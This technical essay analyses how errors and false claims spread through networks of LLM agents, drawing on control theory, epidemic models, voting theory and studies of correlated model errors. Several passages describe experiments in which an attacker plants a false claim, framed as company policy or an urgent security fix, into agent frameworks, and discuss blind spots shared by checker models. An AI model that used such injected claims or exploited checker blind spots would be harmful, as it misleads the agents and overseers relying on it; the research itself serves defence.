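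Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook had none and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each full round multiplied both prices by

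0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

When Eisen's lab noticed the listings, the prices were about $1.73 million and $2.20 million. Ten rounds at this factor turn $2.20 million into $23.70 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. A climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates Eisen's post to 22 April, four days after the peak.

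A test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong. If the rival's price stays fixed, each program settles on a price immediately, and profnath's sets a price below its rival's. Resetting the prices did not remove the cause, because the same two rules would have started the climb again.

A factor below 1 would have stopped the climb, but it wouldn't alone have produced a sensible price. If bordeebook had copied profnath's price, the factor would have been 0.9983 and both prices would have fallen towards zero. The programs also needed a reference outside the loop. If bordeebook had averaged its own estimate of the book's value with 1.270589 times profnath's price, the factor would have been 0.63 and bordeebook's price would have settled at 1.37 times its estimate.

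### The small-gain condition

Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest errors of two agents that read each other's outputs, g₁ and g₂ their gains, and w₁ and w₂ the new errors they add. Then

e₁ ≤ g₁·e₂ + w₁  and  e₂ ≤ g₂·e₁ + w₂

Substituting the second line into the first gives

e₁ ≤ (w₁ + g₁·w₂) / (1 − g₁·g₂)

as long as g₁·g₂ is below 1. This is the small-gain condition, which George Zames proved in 1966 for two stable systems in a loop. One of the gains may be large if the other is small enough. With gains of 5 and 0.1 the product is 0.5, so errors stay bounded. The bound is still 2w₁ + 10w₂, so a small mistake by the second agent can do a lot of damage at the first.

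*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the condition to any number of parts. It collects the gains in a matrix, with the gain from agent j to agent i in row i and column j. If the gains are constant factors, the network is stable when the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1. For two agents, the spectral radius is √(g₁·g₂), so the condition is again g₁·g₂ < 1.

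In a larger network, errors can grow even when the gains around each loop multiply to less than 1. Suppose that three agents all read each other, each with a gain of 0.6. The product is 0.36 around every loop of two agents and 0.22 around every loop of three. But each agent receives errors from two others, so an error of 1 in all three agents becomes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in the next round. The spectral radius is 1.2, and errors grow by a fifth per round.

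The main theorem also covers gains that vary with the size of the error, as when an agent ignores small discrepancies and overreacts to large ones. It requires that, for any combination of errors passing through the network, at least one agent's error shrinks by some margin. Applying the theorem to language models would still require the missing bound on their responses.

A one-way chain always passes because it has no loops, but its errors may still rise steeply with its length, as they did for the forecasting agents.

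Breaking the condition doesn't prove that errors grow, because a gain measures the size of a response but not its direction. Suppose an agent keeps half of its own error each round and adds whatever error it receives. If it receives a constant error of 1, its own error settles at 2, so its gain is 2. A second agent detects this error and sends back a correction of −0.8 times its size, a gain of 0.8. The product of the gains is 1.6, but the first agent's error is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 each round and soon disappears. Agents also correct each other through loops, so removing every loop with a product above 1 would remove some useful corrections.

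### How a claim spreads through a network

For claims that an agent either adopts or doesn't, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a similar condition. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds a particular false claim in round t. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. An agent that doesn't hold it may pick it up from any agent whose output it reads. Each of those agents that holds the claim gets one independent chance per round and succeeds with probability β, the adoption probability. So

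sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − Πⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over all agents j that agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them succeeds.

At first hardly any agent holds the claim, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1 and the square bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. This leaves a linear system:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t)

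The matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and I is the identity matrix. If A has a spectral radius of ρ, the fastest-growing pattern grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round. The claim spreads if this factor exceeds 1, which means

βρ > δ

The small-gain condition gives the same result. If one agent holds a claim with a small probability s, an agent that keeps reading from it will end up holding the claim with a probability of about βs/δ. The gain of a link is therefore β/δ, and the claim spreads if the matrix of these gains has a spectral radius above 1.

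In a mesh, where all n agents read each other, ρ is n − 1. In a star, where the hub and each worker read each other but workers don't read other workers, ρ is √(n − 1). With 17 agents, ρ is 16 for the mesh and 4 for the star. The model therefore predicts that large discussion groups are much more vulnerable than large teams with a coordinator, if β and δ are the same in both.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and let the group interact for five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. An agent counted as having adopted the codeword if its output contained it exactly. The paper doesn't list the spectral radii, but they follow from its description of the links:

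| | β | δ | ρ | Growth factor at the start | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Chain with random reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.98, or 1.83 to 2.45 | 82% |

In the last row, each pair of neighbours had a 30% chance of a link in the reverse direction. Xie and colleagues don't report which links the draw produced. A single reverse link creates a loop and raises ρ to at least 1.

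With recovery rates this low, the criterion predicts spreading in almost any network with a loop. For the mesh, β would have to fall below 0.006 to stop the spread. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so δ should be low here. However, the fits to runs with planted false claims also gave recovery rates of at most 0.1. The close fit of the curves is weak evidence for the model, because each curve has two adjustable parameters and is fitted to only four points.

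### Why the criterion fails for a one-way chain

In the network that Xie and colleagues call layered, links lead only forward, from one agent to the next. All entries of A on and above the diagonal are therefore zero, and so are all its eigenvalues. The criterion becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false. The linear model's growth factor is 0.995, so the codeword should die out, halving about every 138 rounds. Instead it reached 92% of the agents.

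The eigenvalue is right about the very long run, when every agent will eventually have dropped the codeword. But it takes only four links to reach the last of five agents, and the earlier agents keep repeating the codeword in the meantime. If the first agent starts with the codeword, the full model with the fitted β and δ gives these shares:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
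| Share of agents with the codeword | 20% | 38% | 57% | 75% | 93% |

Each round adds almost one agent, so growth is steady rather than exponential, and it stops at the end of the chain. The gain between neighbours, β/δ, is again the better guide, and here it is 184. The response would grow at every link if a probability could exceed 1.

If each agent speaks only once, the recovery rate hardly matters, and β alone determines how far a claim spreads. With β at 0.92, the last of 20 agents would repeat the codeword in about 21% of runs.

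The fitted value of 0.92 may not describe a single link very accurately, though. For the fit, Xie and colleagues started every agent at the average share observed in the first round instead of putting the codeword at the front. This matters little in a mesh, where all positions are equivalent, but in a chain it discards the most important starting condition, the codeword's position.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues placed a false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, in one agent's instructions. They tested six widely used agent frameworks with three or four agents each. In five of them, every agent adopted the claim in every run. The exception was a one-way pipeline of four agents built with LangChain, where an average of 89% of agents held the claim at the end. So a false claim can reach nearly every agent in a short chain without a loop, even though Xie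 and colleagues attribute such cascades to a spectral radius above the threshold.

The notice came through an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow, so the experiment doesn't show how readily agents accept a doubtful statement from another agent. The reverse links in the codeword experiment didn't improve the result either. The chain with them ended at 82%, compared with 92% for the one-way chain, although with 20 trials each the difference could be due to chance.

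### Errors at a central agent

In a star, the hub reads every worker and every worker reads the hub, so an error at the hub can reach the whole group in one step. An error at a worker has to get past the hub first. Xie and colleagues compared the two cases by giving the false notice either to the hub or to one worker, in two frameworks with a hub and three workers:

| | Notice given to the hub | Notice given to a worker |
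|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The linear model predicts the direction but not the size of this difference. Early growth follows the main eigenvector of A, in which the hub of a four-agent star has √3, or about 1.7, times the weight of a worker, but the measured ratios are 6.3 and 10.3. One likely reason is that the model uses the same β in both directions, although workers are told to follow the hub and the hub is told to judge the workers.

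The low figures for workers may also mean that often no agent adopted the claim at all. If the figures are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, one worker that adopted the claim and convinced no other agent would produce 25%. LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next, so the worker given the false notice may never have had a turn. The experiment shows clearly that the hub is the worst place for an error, but it is weaker evidence that a hub filters out its workers' errors.

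### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The most extensive comparison of arrangements is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they later expanded to 260 configurations and six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked in five arrangements:

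- A single agent did the whole task.
- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator assigned work to three agents over up to five rounds and combined the results.
- In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated for three rounds.
- The hybrid arrangement had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to each other.

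All arrangements used the same tools and prompts and had the same total computing budget.

The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4. It is easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible. The single agent failed on 53% of tasks, so even an arrangement that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. Kim and colleagues put the actual increase in task errors at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Dividing the average failure rates by the single agent's gives slightly lower figures:

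| | Single | Independent | Centralised | Debate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Amplification factor from traces | 1 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Additional reasoning turns | – | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |

The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. Kim and colleagues define the factors as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and they estimate it from the tokens in these logs. They don't explain the estimate in enough detail for others to repeat it.

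The definition also fits the independent agents poorly, because they never exchange messages and the paper's own count of error types gives them a coordination failure rate of 0%. Their factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of total work either, because they needed only 58% more turns than a single agent. In the paper's statistical model, the factor had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.66), though it did in combination with the single agent's success rate. The model provides little evidence about the factor's effect, however, because each arrangement has the same factor on every benchmark.

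A separate count of factual errors is easier to interpret. Independent agents made 4.6% more such errors than a single agent, while the three arrangements whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer on average. This gap is far smaller than a factor of 17. Fewer factual errors didn't lead to many more solved tasks, perhaps because coordination used up part of a fixed budget.

The task made far more difference than the average for each arrangement suggests:

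| Tasks solved | Single | Independent | Centralised | Debate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

On financial analysis, the centralised arrangement solved 81% more tasks than the single agent. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined the results. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, all the groups did worse than the single agent, with relative losses of 39% to 70%. To craft an object, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A group split this between an agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked an inventory everyone could already see, and one that did the crafting.

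Error amplification may therefore explain little of the losses on planning. Each agent had a smaller budget than the single agent and used part of it on messages. Giving every agent the single agent's full budget would separate the effect of budget from that of error amplification, though the experiment would cost more. Inserting the same error in each arrangement would also help, but Kim and colleagues did not do this.

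Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If this still holds, the stronger models of late 2026 should benefit from groups on fewer tasks than the 2025 models did. The rest of the statistical model is less reliable for new models. Kim and colleagues report that it picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but in a test on web research tasks with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it always picked the hybrid arrangement, which never came first. In that test, independent agents even did better than a single agent with both Gemini models.

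### Does discussion correct errors?

The spreading model can't be used to answer this question, because only the false claim has any influence in it. An agent drops the claim at the same rate δ whether its neighbours all reject it or all believe it. In a real discussion, agents with the right answer argue for it too.

A simple calculation shows what discussion has to achieve. Suppose that three agents answer separately, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and that their errors are independent and lead to the same wrong answer:

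| Wrong agents before the discussion | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| One | 38.4% |
| Two | 9.6% |
| Three | 0.8% |

If the agent in the minority always gives in, the group is wrong in 9.6% + 0.8% = 10.4% of cases, the same as with a vote. The group can do better than a vote only if a lone agent with the right answer sometimes convinces the two that are wrong. If it succeeds half the time, the group's error rate falls to 5.6%.

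But a lone agent with the wrong answer may also convince the other two, and an agent is alone with the wrong answer four times as often as with the right one. If it succeeds in one case out of eight, the group is back at 10.4%. A discussion can therefore be no better than a vote even if its agents are far more likely to accept a right argument than a wrong one. When errors are not independent, all three agents are wrong together more often, and neither a vote nor a discussion helps.

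In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents that debated solved 47.7% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 37.0% for independent agents. Debate also reduced some kinds of error. Agents contradicted themselves in 11.5% of cases after debate, compared with 16.8% when they worked independently, and left out earlier information in 11.2%, compared with 24.1%. The coordinator reduced both rates further, to 9.1% and 8.3%.

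This doesn't show that the arguments themselves helped, because the debating agents voted at the end and the independent agents didn't. The right comparison would be with agents that vote without debating. The paper cites a 2023 study by Andries Smit and colleagues, which found that debate did not reliably beat the similar method of asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. Researchers could learn more by recording every agent's answer before the discussion and counting how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

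Agreement among the agents is a poor test of whether a discussion has worked, because they can all agree on something false. In their experiment with the false notice, Xie and colleagues also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks in which three agents share one conversation. All three agents had adopted the notice within three messages. Agreement did go along with success in the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, where a median of 2.3% of the agents' text contradicted another agent when the group succeeded, compared with 8.1% when it failed.

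The two results are compatible if the source of the error matters. When agents make separate mistakes, another agent often has the right answer and can object. But agents can't refute a false notice about a data source unless they can look up the facts, so discussion only repeats it. Adding more agents doesn't help, just as it doesn't when all agents share an error in their input.

The effect of discussion also depends on the subject. Pressure swayed Chang and Geng's models in 2.1% of cases on maths and 30.1% on cause and effect. If a lone wrong agent swayed each of two correct agents at those rates, at least one would switch to the wrong answer, giving it a majority, in about 4% of cases on maths and 51% on cause and effect. The break-even point in the calculation above was 12.5%, so discussion should correct errors in maths and entrench them in causal reasoning, although pressure from a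 user or a prompt may be stronger than an argument from another agent.

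## Checks between agents

Agents in a discussion often have only each other's opinions to go on. A check compares an output with evidence, a rule or another agent's judgement, ideally before the next agent acts on it. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that the check catches and repairs. Let d be the share of right outputs that it spoils, by raising a false alarm that leads to a faulty repair. The carry-over rate r and the new-error rate i of the two-rate model then become

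r′ = (1 − c)·r + d·(1 − r)

i′ = (1 − c)·i + d·(1 − i)

In the following chain, agents never correct their inputs, and each has a 2% chance of adding an error:

| | New-error rate | Carry-over rate | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Check that repairs 90% of errors | 0.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| The same check, but it spoils 1% of right outputs | 1.2% | 10% | 1.3% |

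Checking at every link works so well because an earlier error has to get past the check again at each later link. A single check at the end of a 20-agent chain would leave 3.3% of results wrong, since 33% of chains would contain an error by then and the check would miss a tenth of those errors.

The last row could describe a check that wrongly flags 5% of right outputs and spoils one in five of those. Right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that the check now causes about five sixths of the new errors. It makes outputs worse on average if the agent is wrong less than about 1.1% of the time. In Barrak's pipelines, the critic repaired 27% of wrong answers and spoiled 1% of right ones, so it would add more errors than it removed after any agent that is wrong less than about 4% of the time.

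A check that stops the chain instead of attempting a repair can't make a correct output wrong. But if every agent's output is checked and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only 36% of flawless 20-agent runs would finish.

### Errors that the check never catches

These figures assume that the check has a 90% chance of catching an error each time, even if it has missed the same error before. Suppose instead that it always catches nine tenths of new errors and never catches the rest. A test on one agent would still give a catch rate of 90%. But the errors it can't catch enter at a rate of 0.2% per agent and stay, so after n agents a share of 1 − 0.998ⁿ of chains is wrong:

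| Agents | Every error has a 90% chance of repair at each check | A tenth of errors always escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 86% |

A 100-agent chain stays below 5% error only if the check is blind to no more than about one in 40 new errors. A developer can look for such a blind spot by running the same errors through the check twice. If the check misses 10% of errors each time, 1% will survive both runs when the misses are independent, but 10% will survive when the check misses the same errors again. Far more of Singh and Pawar's planted numbers escaped all three checks than would be expected from independent misses, which is consistent with a blind spot.

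### How often models make the same mistakes

If the checker is another language model, its blind spot includes the mistakes that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 5% of the agent's errors. At a correlation of 0.26, it misses 22%, and at 0.36, it misses 29%.

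Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Yet both models in a pair accepted nearly as many false claims when they came from different families (8.9%) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate checker matters more than choosing one from another company.

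The paper also offers a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two models judge the same two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

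*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for Colombian law. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they overstate the share of an agent's errors that a checker would confirm. If a checker fails on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, and gives the agent's wrong answer on 60% of that half, it confirms 30% of the agent's errors.

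More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer errors, but other models checking their work may miss a larger share of those that remain. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would then agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the most useful figures for the blind-spot calculation. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models was wrong on 7.7% of questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. So the other 14 models all failed on about 43% of the best model's errors. On a harder benchmark, the share was 20%. The counts are small, at 16 and 6 questions, but they suggest that a blind spot of one tenth is optimistic for a checker that solves the task again. A checker that can recognise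 a wrong answer without finding the right one, for example by putting a solution back into an equation, may do better.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail together. In a test of 67 models, all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate from the pairwise correlations gave 2.1%. The group included many strong models, so we suspect that for some of the 17 problems, the official answer is wrong or the grading program rejected correct answers because of their form.

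Adding more checkers therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors, the nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. "Wrong" here means that they disagreed with the majority of 100 people, on a set that deliberately included sentences people disagree about, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

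On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But voting helps when models fail on different tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models achieved less than half the improvement that would be possible if their errors were independent.

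### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The theory of such votes predates language models. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine can calculate reliably when each of its parts sometimes fails. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that this must be possible because animal brains do so.

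His method runs three copies of a machine and takes the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that takes the vote fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the probability that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time (η) and the voting part fails 1% of the time (ε), the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. Running three copies of this whole arrangement lowers the error rate to 1.4%, and further repetition brings it close to the voting part's own 1%. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated votes move the error rate towards 50%.

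A real calculation also has to combine different inputs, and a part that needs three correct inputs can fail if any one of them is wrong. Von Neumann's full construction therefore needs a vote after every step and parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The error rate at each output then stays below about 6%, however long the calculation is. This is the same kind of guarantee as string stability, but every further step triples the number of parts, so twenty steps would take about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and went on to study bundles of wires that all carry the same signal, with stages in between that restore agreement within the bundle.

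Later work found less strict limits. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Unger (2007) proved that when each part of a circuit sends its output to only one other part, reliable calculation is possible only if parts with two inputs fail less than 8.9% of the time. The limit is 1/6 (about 17%) for parts with three inputs and 23% for parts with five, the latter according to a formula the paper cites.

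All these results assume that parts fail independently. If all three copies make the same mistake 0.2% of the time, those mistakes pass the vote and accumulate like the errors that always escape a check.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent made a single move and passed on the new position. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

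For every move, the system kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a flawless run:

| Required lead k | Model wrong once in 1,000 answers | Model wrong once in 100 answers |
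|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

The task has to be split finely to keep the cost down, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, the paper's formula implies that giving each agent 1,000 moves would roughly double the cost of a run with a 95% chance of success. With 10,000 moves per agent, an agent's complete answer would be correct so rarely that the cost would rise more than 10,000-fold.

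Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- Every prompt contained the full strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out.
- The position of the disks and the previous move told the next agent everything it needed, and both fit in a short message.
- Software could count the votes without error, because correct answers are identical.
- The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased, so the researchers could estimate it in advance.
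- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step, and the model rarely repeated a mistake when asked again.

The last feature matters most. Adding votes only makes a model's most common answer more likely to win, even if that answer is wrong. In the beer game, voting did not make the agents' orders consistent, perhaps because the model often gave no answer clearly more often than the others.

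The evidence that errors were independent is mixed. In a trial, the model attempted 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. But with an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten mistakes, so the trial could easily have missed a weak tendency to repeat them. In the full run, some moves were clearly harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of votes. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format. Without this rule, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

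Most tasks given to agents lack several of these features. For example, a financial report has no single correct wording, and the agents must plan the work as well as carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and leave open whether every important task can be suitably divided into small steps.

### Splitting work and duplicating it

The puzzle system split the task and duplicated each step. Splitting alone would have given it a million chances to fail, but the extra attempts at each move corrected the errors. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, distinguishes splitting from duplicating for systems where a main agent gives parts of a task to other agents and reads their summaries. Unlike von Neumann's three copies, which do the same work and can outvote each other, these agents do different work, so if one loses a fact,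 no other agent has it.

The paper calculates how many of N findings reach the main agent. An agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability C·b^(−δ), so it keeps a smaller share the more it receives. In a hierarchy with k levels, where every agent receives b findings or summaries, N equals bᵏ. Each finding has to survive k summaries, which leaves

N · (C·b^(−δ))ᵏ = Cᵏ · N^(1−δ)

The second factor is the same for every hierarchy, so smaller workloads don't reduce the total loss from crowding. Each extra level only adds another factor of C.

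The paper estimates δ at 0.34 and C at 0.57 from records of research agents. C comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, which the agent used or mentioned in its next turn 57% of the time. About one in 16 instructions between levels also goes wrong. With these values, a single agent retains about 12 of 100 findings, two levels retain 6.4 and three retain 3.4. These figures probably overestimate the loss, because an irrelevant search result counts as lost when the agent rightly ignores it. C is also based on search results, which differ from another agent's report.

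The "integrity" in the title refers to errors that enter the main agent's context and stay there for the rest of the task. If each of 100 items has a 2% chance of being wrong, a single agent that reads them all has only a 13% chance of encountering no errors. If a main agent instead reads ten summaries, each also with a 2% chance of being wrong, that chance is 82%.

That last assumption is doubtful. If an agent passes on ten items, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, its summary has an 18% chance of containing an error, and the main agent is back at 13%. Splitting protects the main agent only if the agents below it remove errors or their summaries leave out findings that contain them. The paper acknowledges a different weakness in its formula, which treats a single wrong item as a complete failure.

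### A safeguard that tracks claims

Xie and colleagues built a check that sits between agents and leaves their arrangement unchanged. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the check returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. For claims that the record doesn't settle, the check has three modes. The fastest mode passes them on with a warning, the balanced mode verifies those from central agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them with a knowledge base and GPT-4o mini.

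The test used three agent frameworks. An attacker inserted a false claim, either plainly, as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The averages over all nine combinations were:

| | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Safeguard, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
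| Safeguard, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Safeguard, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Check on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Check on who may pass work to whom (CFG) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The headline result is that the safeguard prevents final spread in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is an average for the fastest mode. In the LangGraph framework, this mode succeeded in only 58% of runs when the false claim appeared as company policy.

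Crude interventions by AGrail and CFG kept the false claim out of more than three quarters of final results, but most runs produced nothing usable. Rejecting a whole message because of one claim also removes everything correct in it.

Detecting false claims without correcting them did little good. When Xie and colleagues turned off the step that blocks false claims and sends them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any safeguard, even though the run used almost five times as many tokens. In the formulas above, such a check has c close to zero, however many errors it detects.

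More verification didn't always help either. When the false claim appeared as a security fix in LangGraph, each of the three modes succeeded in 76.7% of runs. A shared blind spot could explain this, but the figures aren't enough to confirm it. The record of confirmed claims could also create a blind spot. If the safeguard confirms a false claim, it will pass later claims that follow from that claim and send back true claims that contradict it.

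## Corrections that arrive late

The error rates calculated for checks assume that each check finishes before anyone acts on the output. But looking up evidence takes time, and agents that share a running result may have changed it before the correction arrives, in which case the correction applies to a version that no longer exists.

Suppose several agents maintain an estimate, and x(t) is the amount by which it is too high in round t. Each round, a checker compares the estimate with the records and tells the agents to lower it by a fraction β of the error. The comparison takes two rounds, so

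x(t+1) = x(t) − β · x(t−2)

If an error of 1 appears in round 0, it is still 1 in round 2 because no correction has arrived yet. It then develops like this:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.56 | −1.08 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.09 |

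With β = 0.5, the estimate is exactly right in round 4. But the next correction is based on the error of 1 from round 2, so it lowers the estimate by another 0.5. Each swing is about three quarters as large as the one before, so the error dies out. With β = 0.8, each swing is roughly one and a half times as large as the one before, even though every correction has the right direction and size for the estimate the checker examined.

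### How strong a late correction can be

Somewhere between these two strengths, the swings neither shrink nor grow. For a delay of d rounds, suppose that x follows a regular wave that repeats every P rounds. A wave falls fastest a quarter of a cycle after its peak, so to keep the wave going, the correction for the peak has to act at that moment. It acts between d and d + 1 rounds after the peak, or d + ½ rounds on average, which gives P = 4d + 2. A wave of height 1 changes by at most 2·sin(π/P) in one round, and this has to equal the largest correction, β:

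β = 2 · sin(π/(4d + 2))

Errors die out below this limit and grow above it. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this result to Kuruklis and to Levin and May, who published in a population biology journal in 1976.

| Delay in rounds | Error overshoots if β is above | Swings grow if β is above | Length of a cycle at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
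| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 rounds |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the safe strength of a correction. The row for three rounds also applies to the beer-game company that ignores goods on order, so its swings eventually die out when it orders 26% of a shortfall per day.

A weak correction leaves a larger lasting error. If something pushes the estimate up by w every round, the estimate settles where the correction cancels the push, at an error of w/β. With a delay of five rounds, β has to stay below 0.285, so the lasting error is more than 3.5w.

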